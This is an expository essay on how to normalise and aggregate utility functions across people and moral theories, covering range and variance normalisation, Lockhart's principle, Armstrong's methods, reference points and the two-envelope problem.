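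Their proof also needs a continuity condition, roughly that small changes in preferences shouldn't cause jumps in the collective ranking. Börgers and Choo (2017) explain in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that the exact wording has to be intricate because relative utilitarianism does jump. Suppose the only options are A, M and B, and Ann's utility for M is 0.5 + ε while Ben's is 0.5 − ε/2. M scores 1 + ε/2 and the other two score 1. However small ε is, M comes first and the ranking of all lotteries is the same as for a large ε, but when ε reaches zero, all lotteries tie.

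Börgers and Choo's own derivation is about a planner whose choices we can observe. Whenever the planner is indifferent between two lotteries about which only two people disagree, the strengths of their preferences reveal how the planner trades one person off against the other. A planner who is indifferent between A and M, for instance, accepts a loss of 0.45 for Ann in exchange for a gain of 0.55 for Ben, which reveals an r of 0.45/0.55, or 9/11. Besides a Pareto condition, three axioms force this rate to be 1:

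- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on their own preferences, so the planner can't give someone extra weight for being in a minority.
- Invariance: changes that concern only redundant options don't affect the rate. Together with separability, this prevents the planner from giving people less weight for having bad taste.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

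The theorem requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, and it doesn't cover some combinations of preferences. Börgers and Choo present it as an account of what a planner's choices reveal, and say they aren't asking how anyone should compare people.

Karni and Weymark's axioms resemble those in an earlier proof that turned out to be flawed. Dhillon argued in 1998 that relative utilitarianism follows from a stronger Pareto condition, under which combining everyone's preferences at once must give the same result as first combining a subgroup's preferences and then treating the subgroup as one person. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *A counterexample to Dhillon (1998)*, refuted one of the results the proof relied on, and they don't know whether the proof can be repaired. Karni and Weymark's proof does not depend on it.

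Brandl extends relative utilitarianism to people who disagree about probabilities. The rule averages their beliefs and adds their range-normalised utilities. Suppose a risky option leads to outcome a in one state of the world and b in another, while a safe option leads to c in both. One person is 90% sure of the first state and gives a, b and c utilities of 1, 0 and 0.9. The other is 90% sure of the second state and gives them utilities of 0, 1 and 0.8. The first person is indifferent between the options and the second prefers the risky one, but only because each expects it to lead to their own favourite outcome. The averaged beliefs make the two states equally likely, so the risky option scores 1 and the safe one scores 1.7. The rule therefore picks the safe option, even though neither person prefers it.

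Six axioms lead to Brandl's rule, and the key one is restricted monotonicity. Suppose society is indifferent between two options and one person is indifferent between all options. If that person comes to prefer one of the two, society must prefer it too, provided that the person's new beliefs and society's old ones agree on the relevant probabilities. Another rule, which takes people's weights from the point where the product of their utilities is highest, as in Nash's solution, satisfies the other five axioms but not this one.

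### Lockhart's principle for moral theories

The same approach can apply to one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to one theory. Its expected choice-worthiness is the sum of the theories' values for it, each weighted by the person's credence in that theory. Even when the theories share a unit, a theory with very large values can dominate this sum despite having very little credence. *Statistical normalization methods* gives the example of somebody with 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a view on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories put the same value on a life, the sum almost never favours lying, even to save billions of people.

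Ted Lockhart proposed the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories as a remedy in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). In each situation, the best available action gets the same value under every theory, and so does the worst. The exception is a theory that ranks all the actions equally, under which they all count as maximally right. Suppose Ann's and Ben's functions are two moral theories, and a person has credence c in Ann's and 1 − c in Ben's. Then A scores c, M scores 0.55 and B scores 1 − c. The person should choose M when c is between 0.45 and 0.55, and otherwise follow the more credible theory.

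Lockhart sets the range separately for each situation, which makes the principle easy to apply but has odd results. If A and M are the only options, each theory gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so the options tie when the theories have equal credence. When B is also available, M beats A. With only two options, the principle amounts to a vote weighted by credence, so it can produce cycles. If three theories have equal credence and rank three options x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, the principle favours x over y, y over z, and z over x. The principle also prevents a theory from treating one decision as more important than another. A choice about whether to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but both theories get a full range of 1.

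The alternative is to set each theory's range once, across all the decisions a person might face. *Statistical normalization methods* prefers this broad version because it avoids the cycles and lets stakes vary, but acknowledges that it is harder to use. Applying it requires knowing roughly where an option stands among all possible options.

### One person, one vote in an AI system

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar rule for a powerful AI system that acts for everyone. The system would learn a detailed model of each person, let that simulated person explore a possible future, and ask them to assign it a value between 0 and 1. The future's utility would be the average of everyone's values. Hibbard concedes that there is no rigorous basis for adding different people's numbers, but argues that a system that couldn't combine them would have to serve one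 person, who would become a dictator. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote". Averaging over many people would also smooth out inconsistencies in how individuals assign values.

Hibbard's method limits the range of people's answers without making their ranges equal. If Ben is cautious and puts his worst option at 0.4 and his best at 0.6, the method does not stretch his answers to fill the scale. His value for M becomes 0.51. With Ann's usual numbers, the totals are 1.40 for A, 1.06 for M and 0.60 for B. The system chooses A, as the raw sum did, because Ben's relative weight has fallen to 0.2. Full range normalisation would correct for his caution, but it would also stretch the answers of somebody who honestly thinks that all the available futures are about equally good.

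### Values that sum to one

Computer scientists who study voting and the division of goods often make each person's values sum to one instead. Aziz collects the reasons for normalising in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. Some are about fairness, such as giving every voter one vote to spread over the options, or measuring how much of their greatest possible happiness each person gets. Others are practical. Without some limit on utilities, a person could claim every item by reporting enormous values for all of them, and researchers could prove very little about how close a voting rule comes to the highest possible total utility.

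For dividing goods, the two normalisations can be identical. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, then getting nothing is worth 0 and getting everything is worth 1. For choosing one option from a list, they differ:

| Option | Range-normalised total | Ann, summing to one | Ben, summing to one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |
| M | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
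| B | 1.00 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| X | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The choice moves from M to A because part of Ben's total must go to X and Y, which nobody would choose. Without X and Y, M would win again. In 1970, Amartya Sen used the sum-to-one rule to argue that the zero-one rule isn't the only symmetrical one. That is true, but it seems hard to defend giving Ben less weight because he finds more of the options tolerable.

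Aziz adds a justification that doesn't require comparisons between people. Suppose an outcome achieves 80% of the highest possible normalised total. Then no other outcome would Pareto-dominate it even after everyone's utility from that other outcome was reduced to 80%, because the other outcome's total would have to exceed the maximum. This guarantee still holds if anyone's utilities are rescaled. But the same argument works for a sum with any positive weights, so it gives no reason to prefer equal weights.

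### Sophie and the absolutist theory

*Statistical normalization methods* raises a serious objection to range normalisation with the example of Sophie. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong, and 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can get. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is worth ten billion happy lives, and the worst is as bad as ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and Sophie can save her family by lying.

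Suppose the family has four members and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. Utilitarianism's full range then covers twenty billion lives, and saving the family accounts for only one five-billionth of it, while lying accounts for the absolutist theory's whole range. After multiplying by the credences, the case against lying is about fifty million times as strong as the case for it. Sophie should tell the murderer the truth, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%. She would have to follow a theory she thinks is almost certainly false in almost every decision she faces.

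This happens because only a function's highest and lowest values determine its scale. The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at one of these extremes, so Sophie's choices almost always involve its full range. Bounded utilitarianism puts nearly all realistic options close together, and its extremes are catastrophes and utopias that Sophie will never have to choose between.

A defender of the rule can reply that equal treatment means equal limits. Neither theory can contribute more than its credence to the difference between two options. If Sophie had to decide the fate of ten billion people, utilitarianism would outweigh absolutism by 99 to 1. It has little influence at the door because, by its own standards, four lives are a tiny part of what could be at stake. On this view, that is fair, because a theory should have little influence on a choice when the stakes are low by that theory's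 standards.

The reply works quite well for Ann and Ben, whose best and worst options are both available. It is much weaker for Sophie, because most of utilitarianism's influence is over decisions that will never arise.

Lockhart's own principle avoids the problem by setting the range using only what Sophie can do at the door, so that lying scores 0.99 and telling the truth 0.01. But this brings back the cycles, and again we can't treat some decisions as more important than others. A compromise is to equalise the average range over the situations Sophie might face, each weighted by its probability. If nearly every situation offers some chance to lie, she should lie to the murderer as long as the average situation has fewer than about 400 lives at stake. Even a one-in-a-million chance of facing the full range of twenty billion lives raises that average to at least 20,000, in which case she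 should again follow the absolutist theory.

### When utility has no upper or lower limit

Sophie's utilitarianism has limits because the formula divides by each function's range. If a function has no upper or no lower limit, its range is infinite, and dividing by it makes every finite difference zero. Total utilitarianism without a limit on population would then have no influence on ordinary decisions, even at 99% credence. This problem doesn't arise in Brandl's theorem, which considers only bounded utility functions, or under Lockhart's principle when a situation offers finitely many options with finite values.

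Hibbard's method avoids this problem by asking for answers between 0 and 1. But if someone thinks futures can get better without limit, their utility function is unbounded, and only a nonlinear transformation can fit it into that range. Averaging the answers would then misrepresent that person's preferences between gambles.

We could also impose a limit on an unbounded theory, but the choice of limit would determine the theory's weight. Doubling both of Sophie's limits, from ten to twenty billion lives, would halve the value of saving her family, even though nothing about the family or the murderer has changed.

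## The case for giving every function the same spread

Range normalisation uses only a function's highest and lowest values. An alternative is to use all of its values and rescale every function to the same spread, so that the average distance between values is the same for each function. Even an unbounded function can be normalised this way if its extreme values are improbable enough.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend this approach in *Statistical normalization methods* by appealing to the "principle of equal say", which holds that moral theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They illustrate it with average and total utilitarianism. If we make the two theories agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism determines nearly every real decision that affects the size of the population, as in Armstrong's example. If we make them agree about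 worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, average utilitarianism determines those decisions. Either choice favours one theory, regardless of the person's credences.

They themselves raise the obvious objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps it should have little influence. The three disagree about whether we can learn anything from equal say about how theories really compare. They think it matters mainly when theories can't be compared at all, or when we want to stop a very improbable theory from dominating. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, in *Moral Uncertainty* by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), likewise defends equal variance for theories that can't be compared.

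They propose three ways to equalise spread:

- Variance normalisation gives every function the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its values from their mean. If m is the mean and σ the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), the normalised function is û(x) = (u(x) − m)/σ.
- Mean absolute difference normalisation equalises the average gap between two randomly drawn options.
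- Mean absolute deviation normalisation equalises the average distance between an option's value and the median value.

Ben's relative weight r is then Ann's spread divided by his, with both functions measured on their 0 to 1 scales:

| What is equalised | Ann | Ben | r | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | M |
| Standard deviation | 0.405 | 0.317 | 1.28 | B |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.24 | B |
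| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.31 | 0.21 | 1.48 | B |

Ben's values are closer together because X and Y lie in the middle of his scale, whereas they are at the bottom of Ann's. Every measure of spread therefore gives him more weight, enough to move the choice from M to B. Under variance normalisation, B scores 3.16, M 3.09 and A 2.47. (These scores leave out the means, which would change all the scores by the same amount.)

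### Say as distance from indifference

The first formal argument starts from indifferent functions, which give every option the same value and so have no influence on any choice. If we multiply a function by smaller and smaller numbers, it approaches an indifferent function and its influence shrinks toward zero. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore measure a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from the nearest indifferent function.

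With two options, we can draw each function as a point, with the value of the first option on the horizontal axis and the value of the second on the vertical axis. The indifferent functions form a diagonal line. Their example has three theories:

| Theory | First option | Second option | Nearest indifferent function | Distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | −4 | 1 | −1.5 for both | 3.54 | 2.5 |
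| T₂ | 3 | 4 | 3.5 for both | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| T₃ | 4 | 1 | 2.5 for both | 2.12 | 1.5 |

Giving these theories equal say means moving each point towards or away from the diagonal until all three are equally far from it. T₁'s strong preference for the second option then counts as much as T₂'s weak one.

The same method works for n options, with one coordinate for each. The shortest path to the line of indifferent functions meets it at a right angle, at the point where every coordinate equals the function's mean, m. The distance is therefore

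√[(u₁ − m)² + (u₂ − m)² + … + (uₙ − m)²]

Appendix A of the paper calls this distance "just the standard deviation", but it is √n times the standard deviation, which divides the sum by n before taking the square root. In the table, the factor is √2. The error doesn't matter when every function covers the same options, because equal distances then imply equal standard deviations. It would matter if we averaged distances over decisions of different sizes, because a decision with a hundred options would count five times as much as one with four options and the same standard deviation.

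A more serious problem is that the result depends on how we measure distance. Suppose we add up the absolute differences between the coordinates instead. The nearest indifferent function then has the median as its value, because moving away from the median increases at least as many of the differences as it reduces. Equal say now means equal mean absolute deviation from the median. If distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the nearest value is halfway between the function's best and worst, and the distance is half the range. The argument then supports range normalisation. (With only two options, the three distances are proportional to one another, so the choice between them matters only when there are more.)

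Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer Euclidean distance because it is the only one in this family that treats every direction alike, so rotating the space leaves distances unchanged. They admit that this preference is partly mathematical taste. The symmetry also seems to have little to do with influence. Each axis represents an option, so a rotation mixes the values of different options. It isn't clear why that should leave a theory's influence unchanged.

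### Say as voting power

Their second argument is based on a concept from the study of elections. A voter's voting power is the probability that their vote decides the result, assuming every combination of other votes is equally likely. The equivalent for a moral theory is the effect of giving it a little more credence.

Let S(x) be the combined value of option x before the change, and suppose we add a small credence p in theory T. The combined value becomes

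(1 − p)S(x) + pT(x)

Suppose T prefers x to y. The extra credence reverses the order of the two options only if S ranks y above x by less than p/(1 − p) times T(x) − T(y). When p is small, the probability of this is roughly

p × k × (T(x) − T(y))

where k measures how likely S is to be very close to a tie between x and y. Doubling the gap between the options according to T therefore doubles T's chance of being decisive.

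The proof assumes complete ignorance about S, meaning that relabelling the options doesn't change any probabilities. This makes k the same for every pair of options in a decision. The chance of affecting a close contest between three or more options is proportional to p² or less, so we can ignore it when p is tiny. Adding up the chances for each pair shows that T's total chance of being decisive is proportional to its mean absolute difference. If every theory should have the same chance, we must equalise their mean absolute differences.

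But how much a theory gains by being decisive also matters. To a utilitarian, getting one's way about a pinprick matters far less than about a million deaths. When T is decisive between x and y, it gains the gap T(x) − T(y). Multiplying this gain by the chance of being decisive gives the square of the gap, and the average squared gap between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance. Equal expected gains therefore require equal variances.

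Comparing the gains of different theories requires a unit, which is what we are trying to find. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deal with this by requiring that the same normalised functions be used to make decisions and to measure gains. The requirement is reasonable, but the result depends on it. If we measured gains on the 0 to 1 scales instead, equalising them would make each function's weight inversely proportional to its variance rather than its standard deviation, and Ben's r would be 1.64 instead of 1.28.

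The assumption of ignorance seems harder to accept. Nearly all moral theories rank destroying the world last, so a little extra credence in one theory will almost never decide between that and another option. Yet the proof assumes that this choice is as likely to be close as any other. As a result, a theory that gives destroying the world a very low utility has a larger variance, and so has less influence on every other choice.

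Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is best, because it is the only method that both arguments can support. That is some evidence in its favour, but a different, fairly natural choice in either argument leads to another method.

### Top-heavy, bottom-heavy, bipolar and outlier theories

They also compare the methods on four kinds of theory. On a top-heavy theory, most options are nearly the best possible and a few are terrible. On a bottom-heavy theory, most are nearly the worst possible and a few are excellent. A bipolar theory divides the options into two groups, such as those that violate rights and those that don't, with little difference in value within either group. On an outlier theory, most options are similar in value, with a few extremely good or bad exceptions.

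The test includes two more methods. Max-mean normalisation, which the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested, gives every function the same distance between its best value and its mean. Mean-min normalisation does the same for the distance between the mean and the worst value, and is equivalent to Sen's sum-to-one rule when the number of options is fixed.

An example with ten options shows how the methods differ. Suppose the top-heavy theory puts nine options at 1 and one at 0, while the bottom-heavy theory puts one at 1 and nine at 0. The bipolar theory puts five at 0 and five at 1. The outlier theory puts one at 0, one at 1 and eight at 0.5. The table shows the gap between the best and worst options after normalisation, with the bipolar theory's gap set to 1.

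| Method | Top-heavy | Bottom-heavy | Bipolar | Outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | 5 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean-min | 0.56 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Mean absolute difference | 2.78 | 2.78 | 1 | 2.78 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Max-mean strongly favours the top-heavy theory and mean-min the bottom-heavy one, although the two theories are mirror images. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods for this reason, which is a good one unless very bad outcomes deserve different treatment from very good ones. They also reject range normalisation, because it gives bipolar theories too much power over ordinary choices. The three measures of spread avoid both problems, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say they have no clear intuition about which of the three is best.

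Variance normalisation remains quite sensitive to extreme values, because variance squares deviations from the mean. Suppose a theory regards all ordinary options as about equally good, but one possible option in a million is better by ten billion lives. The theory's standard deviation is then about ten million lives, so a choice that affects four lives gets very little weight. On these figures, Sophie would still have to tell the murderer the truth. Dividing by the mean absolute deviation, which is only ten thousand lives, would give those four lives a thousand times as much weight. How much variance normalisation improves on range normalisation depends on how rare the extremes are.

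### Measuring from a default policy

Max-mean has its own rationale, although it treats mirror images unequally. A function's mean is its expected value when an option is picked at random, and its maximum is its value when the option is chosen to optimise it. The difference is also the value of learning one's own utility function instead of choosing blindly. Equalising this difference makes the largest possible gain over a random choice the same for every function.

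For Ann the difference is 0.69 and for Ben it is 0.49, so r is 1.41 and max-mean picks B. X and Y are worth something to Ben, so he does better than Ann when the choice is random and has less to gain. Mean-min lowers his weight for the same reason. Its r is 0.31/0.51, or 0.61, and it picks A, as the sum-to-one rule did.

Stuart Armstrong had long favoured max-mean, but in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he objects that "random" is poorly defined. A system that types random characters is more likely to trigger an option with a short name than one with a long name. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, we could count twenty-one equally likely results or give each branch half the probability. A random choice may also produce results that no one would choose under any of the functions.

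Armstrong proposes measuring from a random dictator instead. We pick one of the functions at random, according to its probability, and then follow the policy that is best for it. Each function is divided by

(its expected value under its own best policy) − (its expected value under the random dictator)

and the agent maximises the sum of the results, weighted by their probabilities. With Ann and Ben equally likely to be dictator, the lottery is an even chance of A or B. Each of them loses 0.5 compared with their favourite, so r is 1 and the method picks M. X and Y don't affect the scale at all, because nobody would choose them as dictator.

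The method uses the dictator only to set the scale, so it can still choose a compromise. Suppose each of n functions gives its own favourite 1, a shared second choice 0.5 and everything else 0. The functions all have the same divisor, and before dividing by it, each favourite has a total of 1 and the shared option has n/2. With more than two functions, the shared option wins, even though no dictator would pick it.

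If the divisor is zero, every function's best policy is also best for the function being scaled. Armstrong then gives that function absolute priority and uses the others to choose among its many best policies.

The main problem is double counting. Suppose Ann's function has probability p and Ben's has 1 − p. The dictator gives Ann an expected value of p, so her function is divided by 1 − p, and Ben's is divided by p. The method then multiplies by the probabilities as well. Ann's weight relative to Ben's is therefore

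(p / (1 − p))²

At p = 0.6, her weight is 2.25 times his instead of 1.5 times. The agent chooses M only when p is between about 0.475 and 0.525, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 under range normalisation. If nine of ten equally likely functions agree completely and the other opposes them completely, the nine together have 81 times the weight of the tenth instead of nine times.

Armstrong isn't sure how much of a problem this is, and says that the obvious fixes make the method discontinuous. For example, if we gave every function an equal chance of being dictator, whatever its probability, a function that was almost certainly wrong would still affect the scale of all the others until its probability reached zero, when the effect would suddenly disappear.

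### What fixes the measure over options

Calculating a mean or a variance requires a measure over the options, which specifies how much each one counts. The calculations for Ann and Ben gave all five options equal weight, so X and Y, which nobody wants, together had 40% of the measure. If X and Y had less than about 31%, with the rest divided equally among A, M and B, variance normalisation would choose M instead of B.

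To cover every decision a person might face, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose using the person's fundamental prior, which is the probabilities the person would give to facing different options before having any evidence. If we used the person's current beliefs instead, the scale would change whenever they learned something or made a decision. They might then choose an option knowing that they would wish they had chosen another as soon as they had chosen it.

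It is hard to see how anyone could find out what their fundamental prior is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing which choices are correct, not giving people a procedure to follow. Different people may also have different priors, whereas normalising Ann's and Ben's functions together requires a single one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues answer that combining people's preferences coherently already requires shared probabilities, so requiring a single prior adds no new problem.

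A comment on Armstrong's post raises a problem for any scale that stays fixed. Suppose we normalise total utilitarianism while unsure how large the universe is, then discover it is far larger than expected. Much more is now at stake under total utilitarianism, but its scale hasn't changed, so nearly all our efforts go towards it. If the universe turns out to be small, almost none do. Armstrong suggests normalising separately for each possible size, but notes that total utilitarianism would then get less weight in large universes, and that the results would no longer match those from dividing by one overall number. A fixed scale should worry anyone who adopted equal say to prevent one theory from taking over, though a total utilitarian might not see a problem, since a larger universe contains more opportunities to do good.

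Resetting the scale also has a drawback. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation, like several other methods that avoid comparing theories, can recommend a series of choices that is worse according to every theory the person believes possible. This can happen if we normalise each decision separately. Suppose three theories have equal credence, and a person can accept or reject three proposals in turn. Each proposal is good by one unit according to two of the theories and bad by three units according to the third, which is a different theory each time. With only two options, normalisation makes every preference equally strong, so the person accepts all three proposals. According to every theory, this is one unit worse than rejecting them all. A scale fixed in advance avoids this result, because the person maximises the same weighted sum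 throughout.

Writing code for this method requires choosing a measure. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents that divide their credence between moral theories, and found that earlier work left open which variance to equalise when an agent takes a series of actions. In each state, they calculate the variance of a theory's expected future value over the available actions, counting each action equally. They then average this over the states the agent visits. The definition is circular because the scale affects what the agent does, which affects the states it visits, which determine the scale. The variances stabilised in their experiments, but they also describe a case in which the variances can't stabilise.

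They tested the method on simple grid versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent intervenes. As the number of people at risk rose, the agent needed less credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley towards a single bystander. In another version, utilitarianism favoured pushing a large man onto the track and deontology favoured doing nothing. When the credences were close, the agent compromised by diverting the trolley towards two people.

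Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" action that harms a huge number of people. Neither theory would recommend it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Utilitarianism gives the doomsday action −300, compared with −1 for hitting the bystander. Deontology gives it −10, compared with −1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing. In a single decision with ten people on the track, the agent would need more than 50% credence in utilitarianism to divert the trolley without the doomsday action, and more than about 77% with it. This problem comes from assuming, as the voting-power argument does, that every contest is equally likely to be close.

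### Does standardising make preferences commensurate?

Engineers use the same formula to combine criteria such as cost and safety. Wolfert (2026), in *Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, argues that converting everything into money doesn't provide a common scale of preference. A price of €100 per tonne of carbon dioxide already reflects a judgement about how much emissions matter, and the same euro may matter more to one person than to another. Scoring every criterion from 0 to 1 doesn't provide a common scale either, because it aligns the endpoints without showing that a tenth of one range matters as much as a tenth of another.

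This seems right, but Wolfert then proposes to subtract each criterion's mean and divide by its standard deviation, and claims that the resulting scores share a "commensurate preference unit". As before, equalising standard deviations doesn't show that one standard deviation of cost matters as much as one standard deviation of safety. Subtracting the mean doesn't help either, since it changes every option's total by the same amount.

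*Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (Wolfert, 2026) gives a fuller argument, based on four axioms: only differences in preference are meaningful, criteria need comparable units, they need a common zero, and equivalent descriptions of the same preferences must give the same ranking. Wolfert says that only standardised scores satisfy all four. But range normalisation is also an affine transformation, its result doesn't depend on the original units, and it puts every criterion's worst option at zero. The axioms require comparable units without defining what makes units comparable, so they give no reason to prefer the standard deviation to the range.

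Wolfert also gives examples in which the two methods disagree, and concludes that range normalisation is unreliable. In one, three alternatives score 0, 0 and 100 on a criterion with weight 0.3, and 0, 100 and 60 on a criterion with weight 0.7. Range normalisation puts the third alternative first, while standardising puts the second first. The disagreement counts equally against both methods. The standardised ranking can also change when an alternative is added. If we add a fourth that scores 50 and 0, which is worse than the third on both criteria, the third moves into first place.

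The clearest test is Wolfert's example of two job offers. Job A scores 15 for growth opportunities and pays €50,000, while Job B scores 20 and pays €45,000. Growth has a weight of 0.6 and salary 0.4. The weighted sum of the raw numbers is higher for A if salaries are in euros, but higher for B if they are in thousands of euros. Standardising removes this dependence on units and favours B either way, which is an improvement. But with two options, the standardised scores are always −1 and 1, however much the options differ, so the method would still recommend Job B if Job A paid €500,000.

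Wolfert could reply that the weights should express how much these particular differences in growth and salary matter. The weights would then have to change when Job A's salary rose, and the judgement that makes salary comparable with growth would be in the weights, not in the standardised scores.

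## The case for shared reference points

Anyone can calculate a utility function's range or variance without knowing what the options are. Another approach starts from reference outcomes, whose values on a common scale we already know, and fits each function to those values.

Suppose a function gives two reference outcomes the numbers u₁ and u₂, and their values on the common scale are v₁ and v₂. An affine transformation au + b has two free numbers, so the two outcomes determine it:

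a = (v₁ − v₂) / (u₁ − u₂)

b = v₁ − au₁

We use Ann's raw scale, on which A is 100 and B is 0, as the common scale. She puts a day off at 30 and a day in bed with flu at −30. Ben, whose raw numbers for the five options run from 0 to 20, puts the day off at 4 and the flu at −8. If we are confident that both outcomes matter as much to him as to her, his multiplier is 60/12 = 5 and his constant is 30 − 5 × 4 = 10. His numbers become 10 for A, 65 for M and 110 for B, and M has the highest sum when we add them to Ann's.

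The multiplier, unlike the constant, affects which sum is highest, and it is sensitive to small errors when the reference outcomes have similar utilities. If Ben had given the flu a utility of −5, his multiplier would have been 6.67 and B would have had the highest sum.

A third reference outcome tests whether any affine transformation fits. Suppose Ben puts a broken arm at −20, which becomes −90 on the common scale. If Ann puts it at −200, and we are just as confident that it is equally bad for both, then no affine transformation matches all three outcomes. Either one of the outcomes isn't a shared reference point, or Ben's numbers need a curved transformation. Passing the test would reassure us about the shape of Ben's function but not about its unit, because all three outcomes could still match if he felt everything ten times as strongly as Ann.

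### Money

Money is the most common reference, because people already trade it for many other things. Suppose Ann would pay $500 to have A instead of B, and Ben would pay $300 to have B instead of A. The amounts they would pay for the other options are proportional to their stated values.

| Option | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum if a dollar is worth twice as much to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
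| M | 275 | 165 | 440 | 605 |
| B | 0 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| X | 0 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Y | 0 | 150 | 150 | 300 |

A has the highest total in dollars. But Ben may offer less only because he is poorer and needs his money for other things. If a dollar is worth twice as much to him as to Ann, M narrowly beats B. M wins whenever a dollar is worth between about 1.36 and 2.04 times as much to him, so we still need to compare how much Ann and Ben value a dollar.

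The economist Yew-Kwang Ng agrees that a dollar is worth more to the poor, but argues that governments should ignore this when they judge individual projects. Suppose a project costs the poor $5 million and gains the rich $8 million. If the government accepts it, taxes the rich $7 million more and gives the poor $6 million more, both groups end up $1 million better off, even though $1 million of the tax is lost. Ng argues that rejecting projects for the sake of the poor discourages people from earning, as higher taxes do, because it makes being rich less rewarding, and that it also wastes the project's surplus.

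The same reasoning works for Ann and Ben if she compensates him. If they choose A and she pays him $200, she is $25 better off than under M and he is $35 better off, whatever a dollar is worth to either of them. Without the payment, Ben gets his worst option. The argument for treating every dollar alike therefore depends on how likely compensation is, and somebody still has to decide how much compensation is fair. Ng accepts that choosing how progressive taxes should be requires comparisons between people.

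### Paying in utility

In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong interprets several normalisations in terms of what a person would pay, in their own utility, to replace one way of deciding with another. In each case, the most they would pay becomes the unit of their utility function.

| Method | If the person doesn't pay | If the person pays |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An enemy who wants the worst for them decides | They decide |
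| Max-mean | A random process decides | They decide |
| Mean-min | The enemy decides | A random process decides |
| Mean absolute difference | They get the worse of two random options | They get the better one |
| Mutual worth bargaining | They get the default outcome | They decide |

Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution uses much the same scale as mutual worth bargaining but chooses the outcome differently. Variance normalisation and Nash's solution don't seem to fit the scheme, because they depend on squares or products of utilities.

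This helps show what each method measures, but it doesn't make the amounts comparable, because each person's utility is in its own arbitrary unit. One reader of the post asked what paying utility means, and another answered that it means doing something unpleasant outside the decision to get a better result within it. On that reading, Ann might work 50 hours to get A and Ben only 30 to get B, yet range normalisation would count the two sacrifices as equal. The hours provide a shared reference point only if an hour of work is equally bad for both.

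### One dollar for every moral theory

Another reader, commenting on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, proposed giving one dollar the same value under every moral theory. This is attractive because Sophie's choice at the door depended on the fate of billions of people she could never help, while the value of a dollar depends on what she can do now.

The proposal has trouble with theories on which money hardly matters, because equalising the value of a dollar would multiply their utilities by an enormous number. The reader suggested replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the agent owns, which helps if the theory values at least some of those things.

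Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar is a local property of a utility function, so two very similar functions could get very different weights. The reader replied that most real decisions are local too, which seems a fair answer. But the reader then noticed a worse problem, which is that the agent's spending changes the value of a dollar.

Suppose an agent has $100 to divide between two theories, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and each theory values the logarithm of the money spent on it. If a theory already has x dollars, another dollar is worth about 1/x, so the agent must multiply that theory's utilities by x to make the next dollar worth one unit. Starting from an even split, the agent decides to spend $60 on the first theory and $40 on the second. This changes the value of another dollar to each theory, and recalculating gives about $69 and $31, then $77 and $23, and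 the second theory's share keeps shrinking toward zero. With equal credences, recalculating from any split gives the same split, so the method doesn't favor one.

The agent could avoid this by fixing the value of a dollar once, at some starting split. But that split would determine the theories' weights, much as the default outcome did in bargaining.

### The two-envelope problem

Choosing a different reference can change the result enormously. Suppose someone thinks a human life is equally likely to be worth one chicken's life or a million. If they give the human life a value of 1 on both views, the chicken's life is worth either 1 or 0.000001, which averages about 0.5. A human is then worth about two chickens. If they instead give the chicken's life a value of 1 on both views, the human life is worth either 1 or 1,000,000, so a human is worth about 500,000 chickens on average. The views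 and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but switching references multiplies the second view's weight relative to the first by a million.

The name comes from a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you pick one at random. The other is equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, so it seems to contain 1.25 times as much on average, and apparently you should switch. But after switching, by the same argument you should switch back. The mistake is to treat "the amount in my envelope" as a fixed unit. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, you are equally likely to gain or lose $10 by switching.

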